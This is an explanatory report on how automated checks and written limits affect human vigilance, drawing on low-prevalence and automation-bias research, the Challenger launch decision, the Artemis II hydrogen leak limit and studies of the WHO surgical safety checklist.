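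### Errors become rare behind a gate

A gate can make a reviewer less effective even if the reviewer doesn't rely on it, because the gate leaves fewer errors to find. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders contain errors, or one in 100. If a gate blocks 95 of those, 5 of the 9,905 orders left for the reviewer contain errors, or about one in 2,000.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Some of the misses may be accidental presses of the "nothing there" button, because people who keep giving that answer start to press it too quickly.

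Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people changed how much evidence they wanted before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly.

This change is partly reasonable. When few bags contain weapons, an ambiguous shape is less likely to be one, so a screener who acts at the same probability of danger will need to see a clearer shape. A reviewer behind a good gate may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors without having become lazy. But the organisation added the reviewer to catch the errors the gate missed, and more of them now get through.

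The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases had it. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six found the same 7, and at least one found each of the other 8.

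The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew the second was an experiment with no patient waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, but the opposite happened.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the usual rise in misses when targets became rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. By contrast, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found illegal items 92% of the time when those items appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of the time when they appeared in less than 0.15%.

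The worked example with 100 errors gives an idea of how much such falls matter. The reviewer caught 70% of errors before the gate was added, and afterwards had to catch at least 35% of the remaining 46 for the gate to be an improvement. The table reduces the 70% by the same proportion as the catch rate fell in each study.

| Study | Catch rate in the study | Reviewer's new catch rate | Errors that pass, compared with 30 before |
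| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues: cancer in 50% of cases, then 1% | 88% to 70% | 56% | about 20 |
| Skitka and colleagues: no aid, then a silent aid | 97% to 59% | 43% | about 26 |
| Association for Psychological Science: common items, then very rare ones | 92% to 27% | 21% | about 37 |

If the reviewer's performance falls as much as it did in the mammography or flight study, the gate is still worth having, but it prevents fewer errors than its designer would expect if the reviewer worked as before. If performance falls as much as it did in the game, the gate does harm. The game is an extreme case, because a gate that catches 54 of 100 errors only makes the errors that reach the reviewer about half as common, and the rare items in the game may have been harder to spot for other reasons.

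A gate that really removes 95 of the 100 errors lets at most 5 through, even if the reviewer stops looking. If all errors are equally serious, the main concern is gates with moderate coverage that people treat as nearly complete. A gate with very high coverage can still be dangerous if some errors are more serious than others, because the few it misses may be the worst ones.

### Training, accountability and planted errors

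Skitka's report also describes an attempt to reduce automation bias among 144 students, who did the flight task either alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Teaching students about the bias was the only measure that helped, and it reduced only the number of wrong instructions they followed. Students who had this teaching followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had ordinary training. A second crew member, an order to check and the word "Verify" had no significant effect. None of the measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent, which is the error that matters most for people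 working behind an automatic check.

Evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes people check automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998, *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*) tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so an organisation can't rely on asking people afterwards what they checked.

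Goddard and colleagues were more hopeful. Their list of measures that reduce automation bias includes training, stressing the user's accountability, and changes to the display, such as moving the advice to a different part of the screen, showing how confident the system is, and giving information instead of a recommendation. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing the system's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

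The results may be uneven partly because automation bias has several causes. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user trusts the machine too much, which makes training look like the obvious remedy. The students who underestimated the aid are evidence for this objection. A person who misses an error because errors are rare, or because another task competes for attention, may still have sensible beliefs about the machine.

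Planting known errors makes errors less rare for the person checking. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and showed students where it was after they answered. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

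However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped mainly with Ts. An organisation that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert should therefore choose ones that resemble what the gate misses. If it plants oversized orders behind a gate that already blocks them, reviewers will get better at finding errors that the gate almost never lets through.

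Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of a display the searcher hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Planting known cases isn't clearly better than using two searchers, since the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting them "does not improve sensitivity over double screening".

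### Students and trained operators

Much of this evidence comes from students who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task where mistakes harmed nobody. Such experiments are good evidence that an aid or a change in prevalence causes people to miss more, because the researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a control room, and they can't show what happens to a person's skill over ten years.

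Professional experience does not seem to remove either problem. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the low-prevalence effect. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

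Experience can reduce the effect, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists read about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82% and 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept. Because the figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have with no suggestion.

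Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how often reviewers miss problems at work. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most reviewers at work get no such feedback, so they may miss less than the experiments suggest. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only their more striking results. But Skitka's students still missed events after seeing the aid fail 12 times in about an hour. An operator whose gate fails once a year has far less reason to keep checking, and so may miss more.

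Trained operators, unlike students, may also know what a gate doesn't check. An experienced trader who knows that a gate checks the size of an order but not its currency may look at the currency every time. Skitka's students couldn't learn such a pattern, because the aid's failures were spread over every type of event. Operators who know exactly what a gate checks might do considerably better, but none of these experiments tested that.

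An organisation can test its own staff during their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did. They added mammograms with fictitious names and records to radiologists' usual cases, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only if he or she tried to file an abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising an added case as a test. Setting this up by hand was difficult, but the researchers thought that a hospital could make it a routine part of its quality checks.

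## Space launch limits: Challenger in 1986 and Artemis II in 2026

NASA publishes launch commit criteria, the conditions that the rocket, the launch site and the weather must meet before lift-off, so the people who prepare a launch know exactly which measurements can stop it. Skitka's experiments left open whether people who know what a check covers will look harder at everything else. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 provides detailed evidence on this, because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) published the testimony of the people who took part in the decision to launch.

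Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, described several weather criteria at the Commission's hearings. The air temperature had to be at least 31°F (about −1°C), and there were limits on crosswinds at the Florida runway, lightning near the launch site, and the weather at landing sites across the Atlantic. Some parts had their own limits, such as a minimum temperature for batteries in the boosters. The criterion for weather where ships collected the used boosters was only advisory, so if conditions there were too rough, managers had to discuss it but could still launch.

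### A cold joint with no limit

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died, as *The Challenger Accident* recounts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster. Each booster consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. When the motor ignited, rising pressure had to push the first ring into the gap it was meant to seal. The second ring could act as a backup for roughly the first 170 milliseconds. After that, the pressure bent the joint and the second ring might no longer work.

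Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. According to Create, an engineering magazine, the first ring was too cold to move that morning, so gas blew past it and began to erode the second.

No launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the joint. The 31°F limit applied to the air, which can be warmer than steel that has stood outside through a freezing night. In Mulloy's hypothetical example, the air was 36°F at ground level and 30°F beside the booster, while the joint was 27°F. By the time Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., the air had warmed to about 36°F, so the launch met the limit.

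Earlier that morning, a team inspecting the launch pad for ice had used an infrared thermometer to measure about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right one, where the joint later failed. The team did not report these readings. Its supervisor, Charles Stevenson, told the Commission that the team worked to written requirements, none of which set a temperature for the boosters. He agreed when a Commission member asked whether the readings went unreported because nothing in the launch criteria called for them.

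### Six waivers in a row

NASA did have one formal barrier for O-ring problems. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that gas had eroded the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint to a depth of 4.3 mm and had also damaged the second ring. A review two months before the flight had projected erosion of 1.8 mm at most. In July, NASA placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed, a formal record of a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

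Three senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers: Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters; Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager; and Gene Thomas, the launch director. A written rule required Mulloy's office to tell Aldrich's level about launch constraints, but the Commission found that it had not done so. In 1983 NASA had also dropped a requirement to report flight-safety problems to that level. Aldrich testified that his office would normally have received a separate report on every in-flight "anomaly", but the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

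Waivers were also common. Mulloy said the shuttle had 829 for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, including 213 for the boosters. Probably no one could have treated each of these as a warning.

Reporting the July constraint would not necessarily have stopped the launch, because it came from a problem with a nozzle joint and the joint that failed on Challenger was between two booster segments. But both kinds of joint relied on similar O-rings, and a senior manager who learned about one might well have asked about the other.

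According to the record that the Commission examined, the first of the six flights could go ahead despite the constraint because a leak check had confirmed that the second ring was in place. In a leak check, technicians pumped gas between the rings and measured whether the pressure held. The Commission concluded that this check was a likely cause of the erosion, so managers were treating a pass as a reason to fly when the test was probably damaging the joint. NASA had raised the test pressure over the years, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, giving hot gas a direct path to them. Inspectors found only one damaged or leaking ring in the joints between segments on the first nine shuttle flights, but found such problems on more than half of the flights from the tenth onward. Other things changed around the same time, including the type of putty, so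 the leak check may not have been the only cause.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Mulloy told a management meeting that the cold put no constraint on the boosters. His staff had compared the forecast with the written limits, which covered the batteries and a fuel system. At about the same time in Utah, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, heard the forecast and called a meeting of engineers. They were alarmed because the rings would be far colder than on any earlier flight.

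That evening about 30 people from NASA and Thiokol held a teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. The rings had been at that temperature on the coldest earlier flight, a year before, when more gas leaked past the first ring than on any other flight. Boisjoly had seen the evidence, a band of grease "black just like coal" almost a third of the way round one joint.

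The figure of 53°F was therefore the lowest temperature in Thiokol's experience. Thiokol had no calculation showing that a ring would work at 53°F and fail at 50°F, and NASA's managers concentrated on this weakness. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, agreed in his testimony that much of the temperature data was inconclusive, but said it pointed in the wrong direction.

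Mulloy objected to the procedure as well as the evidence. By his own account, he said something to the effect that Thiokol wanted to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch", after 24 flights under the existing ones. He added that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might have to wait until April. His procedural objection was reasonable, since organisations fix limits in advance to protect them from last-minute pressure. However, the usual worry is that such pressure will loosen a limit, and Thiokol wanted to tighten one. If Thiokol was wrong, the immediate result would be a delay.

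When Thiokol's staff in Utah left the call to confer, McDonald stayed with the NASA managers at the launch site and appealed to an existing limit. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F figure referred to the average temperature of the fuel inside the motor, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". He said the fuel was such a good insulator that a booster could stand in air at 100 degrees below zero for several hours and the fuel's average temperature would fall by only a few degrees. The motor could therefore meet the limit while the rings near its surface got steadily colder.

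Meanwhile, in Utah, Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the managers returned to the call, Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later tried to explain his change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that a motor was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which it could not do. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held. Thiokol needed to show only that failure was too likely. Under the threshold formula, a very small probability of failure is enough to justify a delay when seven lives are at risk.

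Mulloy denied that NASA had reversed the burden of proof and said that he tested the logic of any recommendation, whether it was for or against launching. The Commission did not accept this and concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers at the urging of Mulloy's NASA centre, to accommodate a major customer.

The next morning, representatives of Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle's orbiter, said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch tower. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a "no-go", and the countdown continued. Ice did not cause the accident, but here too the Commission thought that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

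The written criteria also determined which risks Mulloy reported to Aldrich, the programme manager, that night. At about 11:30 he telephoned Aldrich to report that the weather exceeded the advisory limit in the area where the boosters would come down. The ships were heading for shore in heavy seas, and NASA would probably lose some parachutes. Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy did not mention the long argument about the seals, although it concerned a risk to the crew. He told the Commission that the seal issue had broken no launch commit criterion and required no waiver, so it was a matter for his own level of management.

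### Would one more limit have saved the crew?

Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that if the criteria had contained the 53°F figure, "we wouldn't have launched if it hadn't been 53 degrees". He was speaking with hindsight, but Mulloy's explanation of his telephone call supports the same conclusion. If the launch had broken a written limit on the joint, Mulloy would have had to take the matter to Aldrich. Aldrich might still have granted a waiver, as Mulloy had done six times with the nozzle joint, but he would probably have learned that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and even a badly chosen limit could have had this effect.

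Someone would have had to write a temperature limit for the joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that NASA lacked the data to know whether the joint needed a limit or what it should be, and he agreed. Engineers had spent the previous year trying to improve the joint, and Mulloy doubted that any of them were thinking about launch criteria. A well-founded limit would have required tests on cold rings before the winter. If those tests had shown how slowly the rings responded, NASA might have had good reason to stop flying until it had a better joint.

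A limit of 53°F could also have given false reassurance. Joseph Sutter, another member of the Commission, suspected that the seal might be "tender" even at 80°F. With a written minimum of 53°F, managers could have assumed that a launch at 60°F was safe, even though gas had leaked past an O-ring at 75°F.

Critics of fixed checks can instead conclude from the same testimony that people had come to treat the absence of a limit as permission. The ice team's silence about a reading of 8°F fits this well, as does Mulloy's report that the cold posed no constraint. But one of Mulloy's own staff did ask whether the cold worried Thiokol, and the engineers there worked through the afternoon on a danger that no criterion mentioned. Skitka's students missed events because they stopped checking their gauges, whereas Boisjoly and his colleagues saw the problem but could not persuade others to act on it,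 and they had no written limit to cite in support.

The ice team is a better example of displaced scrutiny, though not conclusive. Its job was to look for ice, and its members may not have known that cold could stiffen the seals. Nobody can say whether a team without written limits would have reported the reading.

The two lessons are compatible. One missing limit could do so much damage because managers used the list of limits to decide what they needed to tell their superiors. If Mulloy had been expected to pass on any serious objection from a contractor, the missing limit would have mattered much less. The Commission also noted that NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers.

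### Vaughan's account of rule-following

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how she studied in depth the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's account. She concluded that the people involved had been following NASA's rules in all three cases. The waivers also followed a formal procedure.

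Vaughan argued that the danger grew through this procedure. When a shuttle came back with a damaged ring, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the ring could have survived worse. Managers then formally accepted the risk. Similar damage on the next shuttle looked normal. If the damage was somewhat worse, engineers repeated the analysis and managers accepted that too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She also thought that NASA's demand for numerical evidence put Thiokol's engineers at a disadvantage the night before the launch, because Boisjoly had mainly observations.

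Much of the testimony fits her account. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might show the same erosion and leakage but was acceptable, and Mulloy approved it. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers reasoned that an O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far.

The first objection to Vaughan's account is that Mulloy's office did break a rule when it failed to report the launch constraint. Vaughan's defenders can reply that NASA's reporting requirements were disorganized. The Commission found them scattered across many documents, with little agreement about which applied. That might excuse a manager who misread a vague requirement, but the requirement to report launch constraints was specific.

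Lund and Boisjoly also described the teleconference as a reversal of normal practice. If they were right, conformity cannot fully explain what happened, because the normal rule required those who wanted to fly to show that it was safe. Mulloy thought he was challenging Thiokol's data in the usual way, which is closer to Vaughan's account. The testimony does not establish who was right.

Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that they were in danger of losing a shuttle. But even he did not think all flights should stop. He told the Commission that laboratory tests had given him a reason to keep flying under normal conditions, meaning conditions within the range of earlier flights.

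Vaughan's explanation is compatible with holding individuals responsible, though some readers also worry that it isn't. A culture can make a bad decision seem reasonable to the people making it, but Thiokol's managers could still have refused to overrule their engineers.

If Vaughan is mostly right, adding another criterion would not have been enough. NASA had a procedure for accepting each breach of expectations, and that procedure did not become stricter as the breaches accumulated. This raises the question of how an organisation should change a limit that its hardware keeps exceeding, which NASA faced again with its next Moon rocket.

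### The hydrogen limit for Artemis II

The Space Launch System, the rocket for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, burns liquid hydrogen, whose molecules are so small that they escape easily through seals. Aerospace America notes that hydrogen leaks had also troubled many shuttle launches. On Artemis, the leak was at a connection near the base of the rocket, where a fuel line from the launch platform plugs in and must detach cleanly at lift-off. Sensors measure how much hydrogen collects in a cavity around this connection.

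For Artemis I, which flew without a crew in 2022, NASA kept the shuttle's hydrogen limit of 4%, roughly the lowest concentration at which hydrogen can burn in ordinary air. Leaks above this limit repeatedly stopped operations. According to the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *hydrogen leak delaying launch space rocket*, the sensors and safeguards worked as planned.

After that mission, NASA raised the limit to 16%. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson explained the change at a press conference covered by Aerospace America. An outside test agency had added hydrogen to find out when it would ignite, she said, and "at 16% you could not" ignite it. According to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026), NASA also redesigned a valve that had caused trouble in 2022, altered the hoses, and replaced some mounting hardware with welds.

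The new limit had its first full test on 2 February 2026, during a "wet dress rehearsal", a practice countdown in which the team fuels the rocket. The leak appeared at around 12:30 p.m. NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026) records that operators twice stopped the flow of hydrogen into the main stage because the leak exceeded allowable limits. Using a procedure developed for Artemis I, they let the connection warm up before trying again, and eventually filled the tanks. The leak continued, but within the limit.

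Then, with 5 minutes and 15 seconds left, an automatic system called the ground launch sequencer stopped the countdown. The leak had risen quickly after the team began to pressurise the hydrogen tank, as Josh Dinner reported for Space.com in *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* (2026). During the afternoon, people had time to stop the flow, diagnose the leak and try a remedy. They have much less time in the last minutes of a countdown, so it makes sense to let a machine enforce the limit.

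The stop made NASA miss its February launch dates. Technicians replaced two seals around the connection and sent the old ones for analysis. Officials suspected that vibration during the rocket's slow journey to the launch pad had contributed to the leak. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, admitted that the leak's return had surprised them, since earlier tests of individual parts could not fully imitate a complete rocket. A second rehearsal ended on 19 February, and CBS News reported no problems in its final minutes. A separate fault in the upper stage's helium system then caused another delay, and NASA launched Artemis II with four astronauts on 1 April 2026.

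### Was the new limit a revision or a loosening?

An organisation can raise a limit because it has learned that the old one was stricter than necessary, or because it has decided to accept more risk. In the threshold formula, the first changes the estimated probability of harm, and the second changes the probability the organisation will tolerate.

Several facts suggest that NASA revised its estimate. It changed the limit between missions, not during a countdown, and justified the change with a test run by an outside agency. NASA also tried to fix the leak, which it would have had less reason to do if it were willing to tolerate it. Most importantly, the new limit stopped the rehearsal even though this meant a month's delay. In 1985, by contrast, Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint on every flight it applied to.

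On the other hand, NASA had an obvious motive to raise the limit, because its rocket kept exceeding the old one. It raised the limit from 4% to 16% between an uncrewed flight and a crewed one, when a fire would have done far more harm. Under the old limit, the operators would have had to intervene earlier in a leak and might never have filled the tanks. A sceptic could say that this is the change one would expect if NASA were fitting the limit to its hardware.

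Blackwell-Thompson's public summary also does not describe the conditions inside the cavity, how the agency tried to ignite the gas, or how many times it tried. Hydrogen can burn in ordinary air at well below 16%, so the test result must depend on those conditions, such as how much oxygen is present. If the agency tried 30 times without ignition, the chance of ignition could still be almost 10% per attempt, because a chance that high would produce 30 attempts without ignition about one time in 20. After 300 attempts without ignition, by the same reasoning, the chance could still be about 1%.

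NASA's number also somewhat resembles Thiokol's 53°F. Both came from the edge of what had been observed to be safe, and neither shows how close the danger is. But Thiokol drew its figure from a flight on which the seal had performed badly, and offered it when there was no time for more tests, whereas NASA's came from an experiment designed to answer the question.

NASA's public explanations are an inadequate record of the 16% limit because they describe the data in one sentence and add little else. NASA's engineers may have a much fuller record, and they would need one to defend the limit internally.

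The change looks more like a revision than a loosening, mainly because NASA ran a test first and obeyed the new limit when doing so was expensive. The safe launch is only weak evidence either way, since the shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger accident. If NASA raised the limit again after another leak without new tests, that would be much closer to the pattern Vaughan described.

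## The surgical safety checklist

Operating theatres mostly rely on people to enforce limits, whereas a computer enforced the last limit in the Artemis II rehearsal. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Surgical Safety Checklist, a single page of items that the surgical team confirms aloud. Its conditions are as explicit as launch criteria, but nothing happens automatically if the team skips one. Any benefit has to come from how people use the list, so it tests the supporters' claim that explicit rules help the people in charge separately from automation.

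### How the list works

The team stops at three points, which WHO (2009) describes in its implementation manual:

- Sign-in, before the anaesthetic. The patient confirms his or her identity, the operation, its site on the body, and consent. The team checks that the surgeon has marked the site and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. The anaesthetist reports any allergy, difficult airway or risk of heavy bleeding.
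- Time-out, before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role. They agree on the patient, the operation and the site, and confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns.
- Sign-out, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the count of instruments, sponges and needles and reads the specimen labels aloud. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

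One person, often a nurse, reads out the items, and whoever is responsible for each one answers. WHO wants this coordinator to stop the team from going on until it has dealt with every step, and warns that doing so may irritate colleagues. The checklist therefore relies on a person to enforce it, who may have to stop a more senior surgeon. WHO's manual also lets a team waive the requirement for a working oximeter if its members agree that they must operate without one to save a life or a limb.

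A computer could check some of the items, such as the time since antibiotics were given. Other items are questions with no wrong answer. The coordinator asks the surgeon about the critical steps, for example, to make the surgeon talk and the others listen. Because the list is partly a set of conditions to check and partly a short meeting, researchers who find a benefit still have to work out which part produced it.

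### What happened to patients

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covers eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compares patients' rates of death and major complications before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Both rates fell by more than a third.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used the same before-and-after design on a much larger scale. It compared operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist, and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

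A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, a design that reduces this problem. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began without the checklist, then adopted it one at a time, every three to four weeks, in an order drawn by lot. During the rollout, some specialties had the checklist and others did not, which helps to separate its effect from general improvement over time.

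| Study | Size | Deaths | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues | 7,688 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 215,711 operations | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5,295 operations | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |

The Norwegian result is strong evidence that complications fell, but it has weaknesses. With only five specialties, drawing lots could not produce balanced groups. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total before the list to 55% after it, a change that the review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* criticises. However, heart and chest operations, which had by far the most complications, made up about 13% in both periods. After adjusting for specialty, age, illness and the month of the operation, Haugen and colleagues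 still found that the odds of a complication were about half as high with the list. This figure leaves out 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the list. The researchers also did not measure how similar results were within each specialty, so their margins of error may be too narrow.

### Why the results differ

A general improvement in surgery would improve the results of any before-and-after study. Such an improvement could explain part of the fall that Haynes and colleagues found, although they kept their study under a year to limit this problem. It can't explain why Ontario's rates hardly changed.

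Ontario's hospitals probably had less to gain from the checklist than hospitals in poorer countries. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in rich countries, which was not a significant change. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Few Canadian hospitals could have improved that much. But a better starting point does not fully explain Ontario's results, because complications at the four hospitals in rich countries also fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

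The studies also counted complications differently. Haynes and colleagues gave each hospital a trained, full-time data collector, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which can miss complications that nobody coded.

How hospitals adopt the checklist may matter most. The hospitals in the 2009 study had a local leader, training, and a report on their shortcomings before they started. In Norway, members of the research team gave advice in the operating theatres and posted figures outside them on the list's use. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the list, which gives staff a reason to record its use whether or not they use it well. In *The Checklist Conundrum*, a commentary on the Ontario study, Lucian Leape argued that the list probably failed there because many teams weren't really using it.

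A conference abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina that aimed to change how surgical teams behave. The programme was a response to the uneven results of introducing the checklist across whole populations. A later study by Haynes and others found that deaths fell only at the hospitals that completed the programme. However, hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it might have improved anyway.

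The Ontario study's results are consistent with a modest benefit from the checklist. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This rules out anything close to the halving in the 2009 study but allows for a fall of a tenth, which would be valuable from such a cheap measure. Smaller studies in the 2016 review are just as mixed. Sewell and colleagues found no significant change after 965 orthopaedic operations in Britain. Tillman and colleagues found no fall in deaths at an American hospital, but infections after bowel surgery dropped from 24.1% to 11.5%, although this could be due to chance because the study compared so many types of surgery.

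### Ticked boxes and observed steps

Leape's explanation is plausible because hospital records greatly overstate how thoroughly teams use the list. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched video of 45 planned gynaecological operations in a theatre with a permanent recording system. According to the patients' electronic records, staff had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%. Every team held a sign-in and a time-out, and 80% held a sign-out, so anyone who counted only whether the pauses took place would have judged compliance excellent. On average, about three-quarters of the people in the room paused.

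*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading* reports a still wider gap. An audit of patients' notes put compliance at 100%, but observers in the theatre initially found 3.5%. The two studies cover few places, and a team can know a patient's allergies without mentioning them. Even so, people trusted the completed form too much, and a manager who saw only the records would have had no reason to look further.

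Teams skip some checklist items much more often than others. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, which reviewed 26 studies, found that teams confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure more than 90% of the time but introduced themselves much less often and performed the sign-out in fewer than half of cases. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* describes a 2025 audit at a Sudanese hospital where, at the start, staff had documented introductions in only 22 of 101 operations.

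Compliance is worse in emergencies. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff did not fill in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026). They held a time-out in 67% and marked the surgical site in 20%. These figures come from records, so actual compliance may be even lower.

Even a team that stops and reads the items may not be checking them. In a study by Muensterer and colleagues, the surgeon deliberately gave one wrong detail during the time-out in 120 operations on children. The errors were in basic facts that the checklist is meant to confirm, such as the patient's name, an allergy or the side of the body. Someone spoke up in 65 cases (54%). In the rest, the surgeon corrected the error before the time-out ended. Some team members may have noticed it but hesitated to contradict a surgeon. The experiment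 had no comparison group without a time-out, so it doesn't show whether the routine made people listen less carefully.

### Full and partial use

If the checklist works, patients should do better when teams complete more of it. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with data on three of the Norwegian specialties. Once the checklist was in use, teams completed all three parts in 76% of operations and no part in 11%.

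| | Before the list | List introduced, no part used | All three parts used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 1,398 | 256 | 1,743 |
| Antibiotics before the first cut | 54.5% | 46.1% | 68.5% |
| Respiratory complications | 8.3% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Infections | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

As expected, respiratory complications hardly changed when teams ignored the checklist and fell by more than half when teams completed it. When teams completed only one or two parts, the odds of these complications were in between.

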